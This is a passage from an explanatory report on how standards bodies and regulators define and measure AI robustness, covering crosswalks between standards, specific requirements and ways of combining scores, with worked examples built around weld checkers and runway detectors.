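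Other crosswalks match parts of documents without comparing what their terms mean. The revised crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a risk management standard, matches NIST's broad functions with clause numbers, and it lists the clause on design under both "Govern" and "Map". This helps a manager find the right pages, but an engineer can't use it to convert a test result. NIST checks that each crosswalk on its page reflects the NIST framework accurately, but it doesn't endorse the other document or promise that either document fully covers the other.

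For certification, a translation has to state when a result under one definition also counts under another. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". EASA's definition allows a small change in the output, up to ε. If both tests use the same output and the same perturbations, a system that is stable in the ISO/IEC sense also meets EASA's definition, because a change of zero is smaller than any ε. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system can meet EASA's definition even if its output changes slightly.

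It is easy to overlook the condition that both definitions must concern the same output. Suppose a checker passes welds that score above 0.5, and a little noise moves one score from 0.55 to 0.95. The checker is stable when tested on verdicts, because the weld still passes, but unstable when tested on scores with ε = 0.05. A crosswalk that merely put the two entries for "stability" in the same row would mislead an applicant.

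Writing such translations for every pair of documents would be a huge task. GuardAI's *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards* (2026) began with 886 standards, which make 392,055 pairs, though most of those pairs don't matter for robustness and the research project chose only two standards, both in the 24029 series, for detailed analysis. Even 12 organisations would need 66 translations, one for each pair. Translating each organisation's definition into a common vocabulary would take only 12, which is a good argument for having a shared glossary as well. But a proof about tiny pixel changes and a test in fog could then both be translated as "robustness", though neither can replace the other.

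Translations can also connect law with engineering. *Robustness in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2024) maps the Act's uses of "robustness" to the machine learning literature to help standards writers.

### Requirements without the general words

Engineers can avoid translation by leaving out the disputed word. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) gives a reason to do this for robustness: tests, metrics and thresholds have to suit the operating conditions, and even minor changes in those conditions can require markedly different evaluations. The only international robustness standard the EU had adopted by then was a general overview of methods. The FAA's list of six characteristics partly avoids disputed terms, although "level of confidence" is still ambiguous.

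This approach makes the measurement part of the requirement, so laboratories that share a definition but measure differently no longer reach conflicting verdicts. For the small classifier, a buyer could require the right answer for at least 95 percent of random changes of up to 0.4 and for every possible change of up to 0.3. The classifier meets both requirements at (1, 1), without anyone having to decide whether it is robust.

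The buyer also has to choose properties that an assessor can check. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only query a system from those who can inspect its parameters and those who can see documents such as code and internal test results. An assessor can check the requirement about random changes with queries alone. To formally prove a property for every change in a large network, the assessor needs the parameters, which a supplier may refuse to share.

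Specific requirements make products harder to compare. If one runway detector finds the runway in 95 percent of images in fog with 800 metres of visibility, and another in 93 percent at 600 metres, an airline can't tell which is better. A common set of test conditions would solve this, but several organisations would have to agree on it, just as they would on a shared vocabulary.

The more serious objection is that a list covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose a contract requires the detector to work in rain, at dusk and in fog, and then smoke from a wildfire drifts over the airport. The supplier has promised nothing about smoke. If the contract also called for a "robust" detector, the airline could at least argue that this covered smoke. Defenders of specific requirements can reply that the general duty belongs in the law and the measured properties in the standard or contract,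 which is roughly how Article 15 and harmonised standards are meant to work. That arrangement seems better, but a court may still have to interpret "robust" when something unlisted goes wrong.

### Combining the attributes into one score

A buyer who has results for a dozen properties may still want a single number for comparing products. Under the Confiance.ai proposal described earlier, assessors would convert each attribute's result to a score from 0 to 1, then combine the scores up a tree of attributes into one overall score. Mattioli and colleagues recommend basing the scales on stakeholders' preferences, because a rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 percent may matter far more to one buyer than to another.

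The programme's tree of attributes had four main branches in 2023, but Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues list six main attributes in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (2024): data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. They compare combining such attributes to combining "oranges and apples", and acknowledge that a safety engineer and a data engineer may differ on something as basic as accuracy.

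A common scale doesn't remove disagreements about definitions. In this invented example, the test results and weights for two weld checkers stay fixed, and only the definition of robustness changes.

| Attribute | Weight | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Explainability | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Robustness as the share of unchanged verdicts | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
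| **Total with unchanged verdicts** | | **0.86** | **0.79** |
| Robustness as accuracy in dust | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| **Total with accuracy in dust** | | **0.76** | **0.84** |

A wins if robustness means unchanged verdicts, and B wins if it means accuracy in dust. Changing the weights on accuracy and robustness is unlikely to resolve this. B leads at any weighting when robustness is defined as accuracy in dust, and A leads when it is defined as unchanged verdicts, provided robustness gets more than a tenth of the weight given to accuracy.

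A weighted sum also fails when attributes depend on each other. Suppose a runway system needs to recognise images outside its domain and then hand over to a backup. One system scores 1 for recognition but 0 for backup, because its backup doesn't work. Another scores 1 for backup but 0 for recognition, so it never uses its backup. A third scores 0.5 on both. The third should rank first, because it is the only one that ever hands over successfully. But no choice of weights ranks it first, since equal weights give all three systems 0.5 and unequal weights give one of the other two more than 0.5.

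Mattioli and colleagues suggest the Choquet integral, which gives weights to combinations of attributes as well as to single ones. For two attributes, it takes the lower score and adds the gap between the scores multiplied by the weight that the higher-scoring attribute has on its own. If recognition and backup each have a weight of 0.1 on their own, the two lopsided systems get 0 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the balanced one ranks first with 0.5.

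For six attributes, somebody has to choose six weights for a weighted sum but 62 for the full Choquet integral, one for every combination except none and all. Few stakeholders could give a reason for each of them. The formula also can't determine whether checker A or B is better, because an assessor still has to decide which result to enter as robustness. A buyer who needs a checker for a dusty plant would do better to set a minimum for accuracy in dust, say 0.8, which would exclude A, and compare total scores only among the checkers that meet it.

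### Fixing a term too early or leaving it loose

A definition made official too soon may be poor and hard to remove. The transatlantic list describes standards as the result of negotiations among many parties and "thus difficult to change". If a committee defined robustness as unchanged verdicts because formal verifiers could already prove them, manufacturers would have reason to spend money on proofs instead of collecting images in fog. They would then have an interest in keeping the definition.

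The best reply is that committees can revise a definition and contracts can cite a dated edition. The transatlantic experts amended 24 of their 65 terms between May 2023 and April 2024, when Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reported the new edition. But no aircraft depended on those terms. If an authority had approved a runway detector under a definition that was later revised, it would have to decide whether the approval still stood.

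If a term is left loose, providers and assessors have to interpret it for every product. Mattioli and colleagues reply that vague definitions are not always a major obstacle, because AI and safety engineers may know enough to choose suitable thresholds. This is plausible inside one company, where the engineers can ask each other what they meant, but less so when the developer and the assessor work for different organisations. If one assessor expects 90 percent accuracy in dusty conditions and another expects 95, a checker that reaches 92 percent will pass or fail depending on who examines it, and its manufacturer can't know the result in advance.
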